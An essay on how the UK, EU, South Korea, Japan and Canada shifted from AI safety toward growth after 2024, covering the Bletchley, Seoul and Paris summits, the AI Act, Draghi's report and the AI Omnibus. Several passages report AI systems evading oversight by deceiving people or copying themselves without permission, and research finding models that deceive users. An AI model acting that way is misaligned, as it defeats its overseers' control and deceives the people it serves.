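# The turn from AI safety to growth among US allies after 2024

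## What the allies had promised by 2024, and what happened in Paris

In 2023 and 2024 the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Canada and the European Union presented themselves as leaders in making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. They took a safety-first posture, holding that states should agree on the risks of advanced AI and on safeguards before promoting the technology, or at least at the same time. From about January 2025 they put economic growth, AI adoption and national security first, and several governments delayed, softened or dropped rules they had already passed or promised. The most public moment of this growth turn was a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing declaration.

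The summits dealt mostly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT. The laws cover much more, including software that ranks job applicants. A government can tighten the rules on frontier AI while relaxing them on other AI, or the reverse, so it matters which kind each promise covered.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK convened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the EU agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also raised what is now usually called loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developers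 or users authorised, in ways they cannot readily stop. They made modest, non-binding promises to build a shared scientific picture of the risks, develop risk-based policies at home and meet again. Safety was not their only concern, as they also included a request that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral. According to the UK government's chair's summary, *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) as its contribution.

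A state AI safety institute is closer to a laboratory than to a regulator. Its researchers get access to a model, ideally before the public does, and test whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and whether its safeguards withstand a determined attempt to get round them. They report their findings to the developer and to government, study how to test better, and share methods with their counterparts abroad. Ten governments and the EU stated their ambition to build an international network for this work in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

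The weak point was that no British law required companies to give AISI access to their models. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

South Korea and the UK chaired the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The agenda had already begun to widen. The leaders' text, which the Australian government republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Yet the ministers of 27 countries and the EU were more specific about danger than anyone had been at Bletchley. They recognised that a model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state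 groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China joined the discussions but is not listed as a signatory in the UK government's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

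Sixteen companies made their own promises in Seoul, among them China's Zhipu.ai and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, in the AGORA policy database), each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle. It would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say in advance what it would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation was good enough, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish all this as a safety framework by the French summit. These commitments went much further than anything the governments had promised about their own conduct, but the companies chose their own thresholds and no authority could punish a breach.

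### Where each government stood at the end of 2024

The UK's Labour government, in office since July 2024, had promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had not published a bill. The EU's AI Act had been in force since 1 August 2024. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a general AI law, on 26 December 2024, to take effect in January 2026. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a larger bill called C-27, had been before parliament since June 2022. Japan relied on voluntary guidelines and was considering a law.

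Of the five, only the EU had a general AI law in force, and most of that law's duties did not yet apply.

### How the AI Act is built

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on a longer list of sensitive ones, requires some transparency for others (a chatbot's users must know they are dealing with a machine) and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The legislators then added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, because a model that can do many kinds of task does not fit a classification by use. Each part takes effect on its own date.

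| Part of the Act | What it covers | Main duties | Original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Among others, social scoring, building face databases by untargeted scraping, and reading emotions at work or school (with exceptions) | Prohibition | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | Models that can do many kinds of task | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data; more for models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |
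| High-risk systems, Annex III | AI in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing | Risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, a check of conformity before sale | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery | Largely the same, within the product's existing approval process | 2 August 2027 |

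The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers large enough to affect health, safety or society across the Union. It presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these providers, but under the original timetable it could fine them only from August 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies.

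The Act's duties for systemic-risk models are the part closest to what governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. The high-risk chapters are an older kind of law that combines product safety with protection against discrimination. Delaying the high-risk duties, as the AI Omnibus did in July 2026, is therefore not in itself a retreat on frontier AI.

The summit also came too early for anyone in Paris to know much about how the Act worked in practice. When it opened, the bans had applied for eight days, and the only other rule that applied was a general duty on firms to see that their staff understood AI. Any harm the Act had done to European growth by then had to come from firms expecting the remaining rules and from the cost of preparing for them.

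### The Paris summit

The Bletchley signatories had written of "future international AI Safety Summits", but by 21 May 2024 the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. That was more than five months before Donald Trump won the US presidential election, so later American pressure did not cause the change of name.

The French agenda fitted the new name. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* described the aim as scientific foundations, solutions and standards for a more sustainable AI that would serve the public interest. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said more bluntly that "action" meant adoption. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism, and the main themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and access for poorer countries. CSIS contrasted this with an exclusive focus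 on safety at the two earlier summits, which is accurate for Bletchley but less so for Seoul. The British had capped attendance at 100 people, while the French gathered more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The larger number made agreement harder but suited a host looking for investors.

The Paris summit was designed to attract promises of investment, and it did. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, announced a total of €200 billion, made up of €150 billion already pledged by a group of over 60 European companies and investors and €50 billion through a new Commission programme, InvestAI. Neither total shows how much of the money investors would have spent anyway.

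The closing text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is short and mild. The signatories listed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
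- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- more international cooperation on governance

Nine countries launched a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI. A network of observatories was to study AI and jobs. The participants also noted that, for the first time at one of these summits, they had discussed AI's energy use.

The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they named as such was to "information integrity". They did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds on which ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals by then. CSIS concluded that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That roughly describes what had happened to the Bletchley agenda, though it is not strictly correct, because the signatories did write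 that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety".

About 60 governments signed the summit statement, including China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU. Counts vary between reports, partly because the list changed. Macron had said that countries could still sign in the hours after the summit, as City AM reported in *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The Élysée's press copy lists 57 countries (Estonia appears twice), along with bodies that are not states, such as the OECD and the company Hugging Face. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada published adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. News coverage focused on the UK and the US, but Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye, all parties to the Bletchley Declaration, are not on the list either.

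### Vance's speech and the American refusal

Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for not signing the declaration. CSIS relays accounts that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral governance and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The closest thing to an official explanation is the speech US Vice President JD Vance gave on the second day (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025), although he never mentioned the declaration in it.

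His central claim was that AI might prove as important as the steam engine, and that heavy regulation now could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also argued that those who press hardest for safety rules are often companies that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a given rule would protect the public or the incumbent. As evidence that rules do damage, he cited two EU laws. He said that the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, makes American firms police speech, and that the GDPR, which covers data protection, costs small firms so much that some block European users.

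He also told the hall that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". It would go to those who built power stations and chip factories, he said, and too many of America's friends were driving out industry and reliable electricity. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would make workers more productive without replacing them. Near the end he conceded that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but said the focus now had to be on opportunity.

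The US also offered partnership. Other countries could use American AI and follow the American regulatory model if it suited them, and the US argued that they would do better that way than by tying themselves to technology from authoritarian states. But it warned that it would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. For an ally deciding what to do about its own AI bill, that warning may well have mattered more than the argument about the steam engine.

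The speech makes a weak case against frontier safety rules. Vance gave no estimate of what any rule had cost and did not address the dangers described at Bletchley. He did not name the AI Act either. GZERO Media, in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), reported that he had called it onerous, but the only European laws he names in the transcript are the two older ones on content and data. His point about incumbents is better. Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, took it seriously in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. They noted that it is essentially an antitrust argument, and that anyone who makes it sincerely should also want to curb the power of the largest AI companies, which they doubted the administration would do.

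Vance left before von der Leyen spoke, but the US and Europe were somewhat less divided than his departure made them look. She also chose optimism as her theme, and both she and Macron said they wanted less red tape, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Unlike Vance, Macron held that people will not accept AI without rules that let them trust it. One American journalist wrote that week that Europe "appears to be having second thoughts" about its tough laws, a line Semafor quoted in *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

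### The British refusal

The British government gave its own reason for refusing to sign. A spokesperson told reporters that it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and not enough on the "harder questions around national security", as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Taken at face value, the objection was that the declaration did too little about danger.

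Whether or not the explanation should be taken at face value, the government stuck to it. Lord Vallance repeated the two points almost word for word in a written answer to Parliament on 26 February, as did Baroness Twycross (2025) in a letter of 24 July. Feryal Clark, another minister, added on 7 March that British negotiators had worked for wording that balanced opportunity with security but had not got agreement on all of it. According to PYMNTS, an unnamed British official had already told Reuters much the same and contrasted the approach in Paris with that of the 2023 summit.

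The texts give the objection some support. Governments named cyber and biological dangers at Bletchley but not in Paris, and this is probably the reason for it. A footnote in the French press copy also limits the statement to civil uses of AI, but that can hardly have been the reason, since according to the footnote the earlier summits did the same, and the UK signed at those.

There are still reasons to doubt the government's explanation. No minister identified the passage it objected to, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street also said that the declaration failed to reflect British positions on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. This second explanation leaves room for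 a growth motive. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the decision to strategic alignment with the US and an existing British preference for lighter regulation. Downing Street denied that the decision had anything to do with Washington.

These explanations could all be true, and the public evidence is not enough to tell how much each mattered. It does show that whether a country signed in Paris is a poor measure of whether it had turned away from safety. Japan, South Korea and Canada signed a text with almost nothing about frontier risk. The UK refused to sign the same text while asking for more on security, and within days renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

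Some people think the allied governments were right to turn towards growth, because they had promised rules for uncertain dangers and then watched investment go elsewhere. Others think it was a mistake to drop the subject of safety just as the models were becoming more capable. A third group points out that the AI Act was still law after Paris and that the Bletchley promises had never bound anyone, so what governments said may have changed much more than what they were obliged to do.

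## The case that safety-first policy had become untenable

Defenders of the growth turn mostly accept that AI can do harm. Their complaint is that allied governments were trying to govern an industry they barely had, and were paying for it with growth they badly needed. The argument has five premises:

1. A country without an AI industry of its own has little say over how AI is built.
2. Compliance costs fall hardest on smaller domestic firms.
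3. Rules that one country or bloc adopts alone send investment and new models elsewhere, without making the world safer.
4. Slow adoption is itself a harm, because it prolongs weak productivity, leaves ageing countries short of workers and keeps public services poor.
5. Existing law already covers most of the harms AI really causes.

If all five hold, a government that puts new safety rules first gives up growth and influence and gets little safety in return. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of the economic argument.

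### Draghi's report

In September 2023, two months before Bletchley, the European Commission asked Draghi for a report on the EU's competitiveness. It published the report, *The future of European competitiveness*, on 9 September 2024, eight weeks before the US election. The Commission based its January 2025 economic plan, the "competitiveness compass", on his analysis.

Draghi's main worry was productivity. In his figures, EU labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell back below 80%. He attributed most of the divergence to digital technology. Outside the main technology sectors, European productivity grew about as fast as American productivity between 2000 and 2019. The EU's workforce is also projected to shrink by close to 2 million people a year by 2040, and at its recent productivity growth rate of 0.7% a year, the EU would only keep its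 GDP constant until 2050. Draghi saw AI as a second chance for Europe, which had largely missed the first wave of the internet.

Draghi found Europe far behind on AI itself. The first two rows below come from his report, and the third comes from a speech he gave a year later, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025).

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |
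| Share of global funding for leading AI start-ups | 6% | 61% | 17% |
| Large foundation models produced in 2024 | 3 | 40 | 15 |

Draghi dates Europe's productivity gap to the mid-1990s, some twenty years before even the GDPR applied, so AI regulation cannot have opened it. He must be claiming that regulation will stop Europe from closing it.

He was also milder about the AI Act than his reputation suggests, and did not ask the EU to repeal it. In the second volume of the European Commission report, he called the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable" but objected to their complexity and overlaps, which he thought could shut European companies out of early AI innovation. He wrote of an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that would encourage investment, though he wanted the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". He proposed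 simpler rules, especially for small firms; uniform enforcement of the GDPR; a regular review of AI law, for example every three years; and better-coordinated "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

Accounts of Draghi's argument lost its nuance. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that he had criticized those two laws most sharply. *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, used his report to support a broader cause.

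### The argument, premise by premise

**Influence over AI requires a domestic industry.** Draghi feared that Europe would come to depend entirely on models designed abroad, first for general uses and then in banking, health and cars. By his count, 73% of the foundation models (general models on which others build products) developed since 2017 were American. A government that only buys such models can refuse them, but it has little say in how developers train them. The obvious objection is that a market of 440 million consumers gives the EU power over products it does not make, as the GDPR showed. Growth-first thinkers reply that a dependent buyer cannot use that power freely, and Draghi said in 2025 that dependencies limit Europe's ability to respond even where its economic weight is considerable. I think this explains well why the EU might lose a dispute with Washington, but it doesn't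 show that a few more European models would change what American labs do.

Compliance weighs most heavily on small firms because much of its cost is fixed. A company has to work out which rules apply and document its system whether it employs twenty people or twenty thousand. In the European Commission report, Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, and concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could bear the burden. In June 2025, dozens of start-ups and investors, including Synthesia and Lovable, publicly asked the EU to pause the AI Act, Sifted reported.

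Draghi wanted to exempt small firms from rules that only large companies can follow. But he also noted that rules which start at a certain size are one reason European companies stay small, which suggests that exemptions alone would not solve the problem. Neither point matters much for the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, since few companies of any nationality can afford to train a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Growth-first thinkers can at most object that the threshold would also apply to a European challenger as soon as it caught up.

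**Rules adopted alone drive business away.** Of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups that reach a value of over $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024. The separate claim about safety is that if a Californian company is going to train a dangerous model anyway, a European rule may keep the model off the European market but will not keep out a pathogen designed with its help.

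Critics answer that companies leave for other reasons. Draghi himself also blames scarce capital, a shortage of skilled people and a market still divided along national lines. Fortune (2026) adds electricity at two to three times the American price. The AI Act was supposed to reduce the fragmentation, since the Council of the EU says it "establishes a single market" for trustworthy AI. Those who want looser rules reply that cheap power and deep capital markets take many years to build, whereas regulation, Draghi said in 2025, is where the Union "can act fastest and most decisively". That is a fair reason to start with the rules, even if they caused little of the problem.

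**Slow adoption is a harm.** I think this is the most important premise, because it challenges the idea that waiting is cautious. If a tool that spots tumours earlier reaches hospitals two years late, some patients are worse off, though no one will record them as harmed by regulation. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation argued in *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) that AI's economic effect comes mainly from its spread across firms, and much less from frontier breakthroughs. Draghi found that 30% of large EU businesses had adopted AI by 2023, against 7% of small and medium-sized ones. Ursula von der Leyen was still making the case for faster adoption on 30 November 2026, when she received a plan for industrial AI and said that innovation must reach "our hospitals, factories and farms in months" (IO+, *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI*, 2026).

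But the Act leaves most everyday uses alone, so it can hardly explain why a small manufacturer has yet to try AI for stock control. Growth-first thinkers reply that the Act treats some of the most valuable uses, such as those in medicine and machinery, as high-risk, and that uncertainty about the rules holds firms back before any duty applies. It is less clear how much is at stake, since Draghi conceded that estimates of AI's effect on overall productivity were still uncertain.

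Fast adoption can also conflict with building a domestic industry. A hospital or factory that wants AI quickly can buy an American model, which deepens the dependence Draghi feared. He proposed concentrating on industry-specific AI, trained on European data, in fields where European firms are already strong. In 2025 he said these firms held more than half of the world market in industrial automation.

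**Existing law already covers most of the harms that AI rules target.** Employers may not discriminate, whether or not they use software, and manufacturers already need approval for medical devices. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), complained that the AI Act's requirements would apply to medical devices, machinery and radio equipment alongside the safety laws for those products. It preferred the more flexible arrangement that the Act already uses for some other products. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, gives independent support to part of this complaint. It found that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted individually but that together they create significant complexity.

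In the foreword to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a project manager at the German foundation accepts the case for simplification but takes it to mean more precise regulation, with clear responsibilities, rather than deregulation.

The premise is much weaker for frontier AI. Employment law and product-safety law were written for other purposes and do little to address a model that copies itself without permission or helps someone make a biological weapon. Draghi proposed basing enforcement on assessment after the fact, "judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". This is close to what AISI was set up to do, provided "capabilities" includes what testers find before release. But it is a poor way to handle the catastrophes described at Bletchley if regulators must wait until someone has been hurt.

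### The call for a pause

Draghi went further at a conference in Brussels on 16 September 2025, a year after his report. He said of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems that "implementation of this stage should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks" (Euronews, 2025; PYMNTS). More than 40 company chiefs had already asked in July for a two-year pause, but Draghi gave the idea much more weight.

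By 2025 he wanted to pause only part of the Act, the rules for AI in areas such as critical infrastructure and health. In 2024 his example of an overcautious law had been a frontier rule, the computing threshold for general-purpose models. He now said that the first rules, including the bans, had been introduced "without major complications", and that codes of practice signed by most major developers had helped to clarify responsibilities. On cost, he criticised the GDPR most harshly, saying it had raised the price of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with their American peers, but he gave no such figure for the AI Act.

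Draghi could hardly have measured the effects of the high-risk duties, because they had not yet started. He conceded this with the phrase "until we better understand the drawbacks". He was asking for precaution towards a regulation whose effects nobody had measured, much as its supporters ask for precaution towards the technology.

### The argument outside the EU

Outside the EU, companies could complain only about the cost of complying with AI-specific rules they expected, so governments relied on other arguments against safety-first policy.

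South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, alongside the US and China. It has large chip makers and its own model developers, so it can argue more plausibly than most countries that a strong AI industry will bring it influence, and it has more to lose if rules slow those companies down. Japan's case starts with labour, because its population is ageing and shrinking. Japanese people and firms have also been slow to take up generative AI. Ministers had no burdensome AI law to blame, and they argued for promoting AI mainly by pointing to the harm of slow adoption.

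Canada and the UK share a different grievance. Both produced much of the research behind modern AI, but American companies earned most of the money from it (Google owns DeepMind, Britain's best-known laboratory). Both also have weak productivity growth. In June 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, argued for putting economic benefits ahead of regulation. British ministers also hoped that AI would relieve the health service and other strained public services. In both countries, "sovereignty" means having computing capacity and companies that a foreign government cannot switch off. This is an odd argument for light regulation, because a country worried about depending on American companies might equally want more power over them.

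### Too costly, or impossible to defend?

People who call safety-first policy "untenable" often conflate the claim that the rules slowed growth too much with the claim that no ally could keep them once Washington objected. Either claim could be true without the other. A rule might cost European firms nothing and still provoke American tariffs, or it might do real damage at home while the White House ignored it.

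Draghi's report supports only the first claim. He was working on it long before Donald Trump returned to office, and he recommended simpler rules because he thought Europe needed them. The second claim rests on the fact that the allies Vance warned in Paris depend on the US for defence, chips and models. In 2025 Draghi recalled that people had cited Europe's reliance on American defence as one reason for accepting a trade deal largely on American terms, but he did not use that reliance to justify a pause in the AI Act.

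Calling safety-first policy impossible seems too strong. The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models, many of them American, still took effect on schedule, six months after Vance's warning. There is also little sign that voters were demanding lighter rules. Draghi cited a survey in which almost 70% of European workers favoured government restrictions on AI, though to protect jobs rather than to prevent catastrophe.

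The two claims also imply different concessions. A government worried about costs would first ease the rules that burden its own small firms and manufacturers, which in the EU are the high-risk rules. A government giving way to Washington would start with the rules that American developers dislike most.

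## The case that the turn was a mistake

Critics attacked the growth turn before the Paris summit opened. A draft of the declaration appeared the week before in Transformer's *Leaked*, and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, urged governments not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". European rights groups began campaigning in the summer of 2025, when governments and companies started pressing for a delay to the AI Act.

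Critics make four arguments. Safeguards help people trust AI, so weakening them slows the growth that governments wanted. The risks from frontier AI were rising just as governments began paying less attention to them. Middle-sized powers had some influence over how others build AI, and gave it up. And a government that changes its deadlines late punishes the firms that prepared for them. These arguments are independent, and few critics make all four.

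### Does trust make people use AI?

In the trust argument, critics accept the goal of putting growth first but dispute the means. They argue that safeguards give people a reason to trust AI, that people who trust it use it more, and that wider use brings growth. Four days before the summit, FLI warned in its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) that without government action a lack of trust would "likely delay widespread AI adoption", but it cited no evidence for this.

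Some polls support this view. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 38% of respondents named lack of trust as a barrier to adoption. More British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy (39%) than as an opportunity (20%).

Growth-first thinkers reply that people often claim "trust drives adoption" but seldom measure whether it does. The barriers people report to pollsters may not match their behavior. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that people have adopted AI tools far faster than they did the internet or the personal computer, despite mixed feelings about AI. It cites a survey in which 55% of US adults used such tools, and Microsoft's estimates of use, which range from under 30% in Denmark to over 60% in Singapore.

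Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, examined the gap between trust and use in two survey experiments in the United States. In the first, they varied the features of AI technologies in several fields, including surgery, self-driving cars, police surveillance and armed drones, to see when people would be more willing to use a technology than to trust it. In the second, they looked for the beliefs behind that willingness. PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI* (2023) reported that people could support AI while doubting its trustworthiness because they feared missing out, expected later versions to be better, or thought that efficiency and other benefits outweighed the risks.

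So people can want AI without fully trusting it. They might still use more of it if they trusted it more, and the experiments recorded attitudes to described technologies rather than actual use. Other research measures only trust. In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary about how far they trust automated decisions, which leaves open whether trust changes what they do.

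The critics also need to show that regulation creates trust, since people may want rules without being reassured by them. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion polls, found general support for careful regulation but often only low to moderate trust in governments and technology companies to do it well.

The trust argument is more plausible where one person chooses on behalf of others. A hospital manager who buys a diagnostic tool is responsible for patients who didn't choose it, and may reasonably want proof that it was independently tested. To learn how much this matters, researchers would have to compare similar hospitals or firms under stricter and looser rules.

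### Rising risks

In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that AI systems might be comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would be by 2030. He warned that small groups could misuse such systems to make biological or chemical weapons, and that the systems could act dangerously on their own. Anthropic's researchers had found that models may deceive users even after training that seems innocuous.

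This argument doesn't require certainty that a catastrophe will happen. Governments need years to develop tests, pass laws and negotiate agreements. If Amodei's dates were even roughly right, a year spent on other things used up much of the time they had.

Governments had also received expert advice shortly before the summit, when nearly 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticised the organisers for relegating the report to a side event, and the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, for dismissing existential risks as "science fiction". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported Bengio as saying that leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and had missed the opportunity. Amodei said on a podcast,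 quoted in Reece (2025), that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the conference were "going to look like fools".

The most direct reply came from Mark MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, favours testing AI models, but he thinks the fear of human extinction has always distracted people from real dangers such as cyberattacks, disinformation, biased algorithms and amateurs making biological weapons. He pointed out that the British and American institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, and he expected such work to continue under AISI's new name.

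In his reply, MacCarthy shares Amodei's worries about biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they mainly disagree about loss of control. He makes a stronger case when he suggests that governments had not entirely ignored the risks. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the summit was a disaster, noted in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that all the major Western developers had now published safety frameworks, though he thought little of Meta's.

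Growth-first thinkers can apply Vance's point about incumbents to Amodei, who also has a commercial interest in describing AI as immensely powerful. That is a reason to check his forecasts against other people's. The objection is weaker against Bengio, who was not selling a model.

### Influence given away

A country that doesn't build frontier models can still affect how others build them. It can help write the technical standards that companies follow, test models well enough that developers want its results, or make access to its market depend on safeguards. A company that would rather not make a separate version for each market may follow the strictest rules everywhere. When those rules are the EU's, this is known as the "Brussels effect".

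FLI wanted France to use the summit in this way. It recommended building the voluntary promises from Seoul into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and persuading non-EU countries to put them into law. It also suggested that two national institutes, such as Britain's and Japan's, test a model together and present the results. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raised the possibility of a British and European "AI risk management bloc" that would treat safety expertise as a competitive advantage.

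Critics saw Europe moving towards the American approach. Tasioulas and colleagues described a "Trump factor" nudging the EU in that direction, and noted that the EU had dropped its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised the rules on compensation for people harmed by AI. In September 2025, over 40 NGOs and individuals asked the European Commission to stand firm against American threats of sanctions (AlgorithmWatch, *Over 40 NGOs call for a firm stance against US threats*, 2025). The same month, a coalition of digital rights groups warned that more delay to the AI Act would damage the EU's credibility as a champion of AI that respects rights (Biometric Update, *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*).

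Growth-first thinkers answer that most of this influence never existed, since AISI tests models only because developers let it. Transformer, one of the critics, called AI safety a "collective action" problem, in which each country puts its own interests first unless all of them agree. That reasoning also supports the growth-first side, because it gives a country a reason not to regulate alone.

But the reply is weaker if several middle powers act together, as RUSI and FLI had in mind. A company can give up the British market more easily than the British, European, Japanese, Korean and Canadian markets at once. The allies had begun to cooperate on testing at Seoul but had no common rules for access to their markets, so they lost mainly a chance to build influence.

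### Changing the deadlines

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One hires lawyers, documents its data and redesigns its product to meet the AI Act's duties by August 2026. The other waits. If the EU then postpones those duties, the first company has spent money that its rival saved, and both have a reason to wait next time.

Rights groups made this argument more generally, as a matter of legal certainty. In July 2025 a coalition used the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), to oppose any "stop the clock" delay. Companies wanted a delay partly because the technical standards for complying were not ready. The signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for holding up the standards. That autumn, in Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, a larger coalition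 argued that the EU's digital laws already gave companies legal clarity and that companies needed guidance on them.

Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the chief executives who had asked for a pause in July complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations. A small company could not prepare properly without the standards, whoever had delayed them. National governments were late too. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), from September, protested that they were missing the deadline to appoint the authorities meant to enforce the Act. The signatories wanted governments to act faster, but a company could equally take the missed deadline as a reason to postpone the duties. The rights groups gave no figures for how many firms had prepared or what they had spent, so the size of the penalty for preparing early is unknown.

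Critics had better evidence on a narrower point, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to abolish a registration duty as part of the AI Omnibus. Under Article 49(2) of the AI Act, a provider whose system falls in a sensitive area, but who decides that it is not high-risk, must still register it in a public EU database, so regulators can see who has exempted themselves. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that, by the Commission's own estimate, abolishing this duty would save a company about €100, which seems too little to make Europe more competitive.

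The European Parliament and the Council both wanted to keep the registration duty, although providers would no longer have to enter their reason for claiming an exemption. EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026) still objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, that human rights bodies would find it harder to get documents directly from companies, and that medical AI would lose some protections. Negotiators agreed on the final text of the AI Omnibus on 7 May 2026. In Amnesty International's *EU*, nine groups then asked lawmakers to reject it, but it became law in July.

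| Date | Published by | Who signed | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | EDRi | 43 organisations and 9 individuals | Enforce the AI Act without delaying or reopening it |
| 23 September 2025 | EDRi | 31 organisations | Put the Act into effect nationally on time |
| Autumn 2025 | Amnesty International | 127 organisations, including trade unions | Stop reopening the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws |
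| 11 February 2026 | EDRi | 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals | Keep the registration duty |
| 15 April 2026 | EDRi | 41 organisations | Reject the AI Omnibus |
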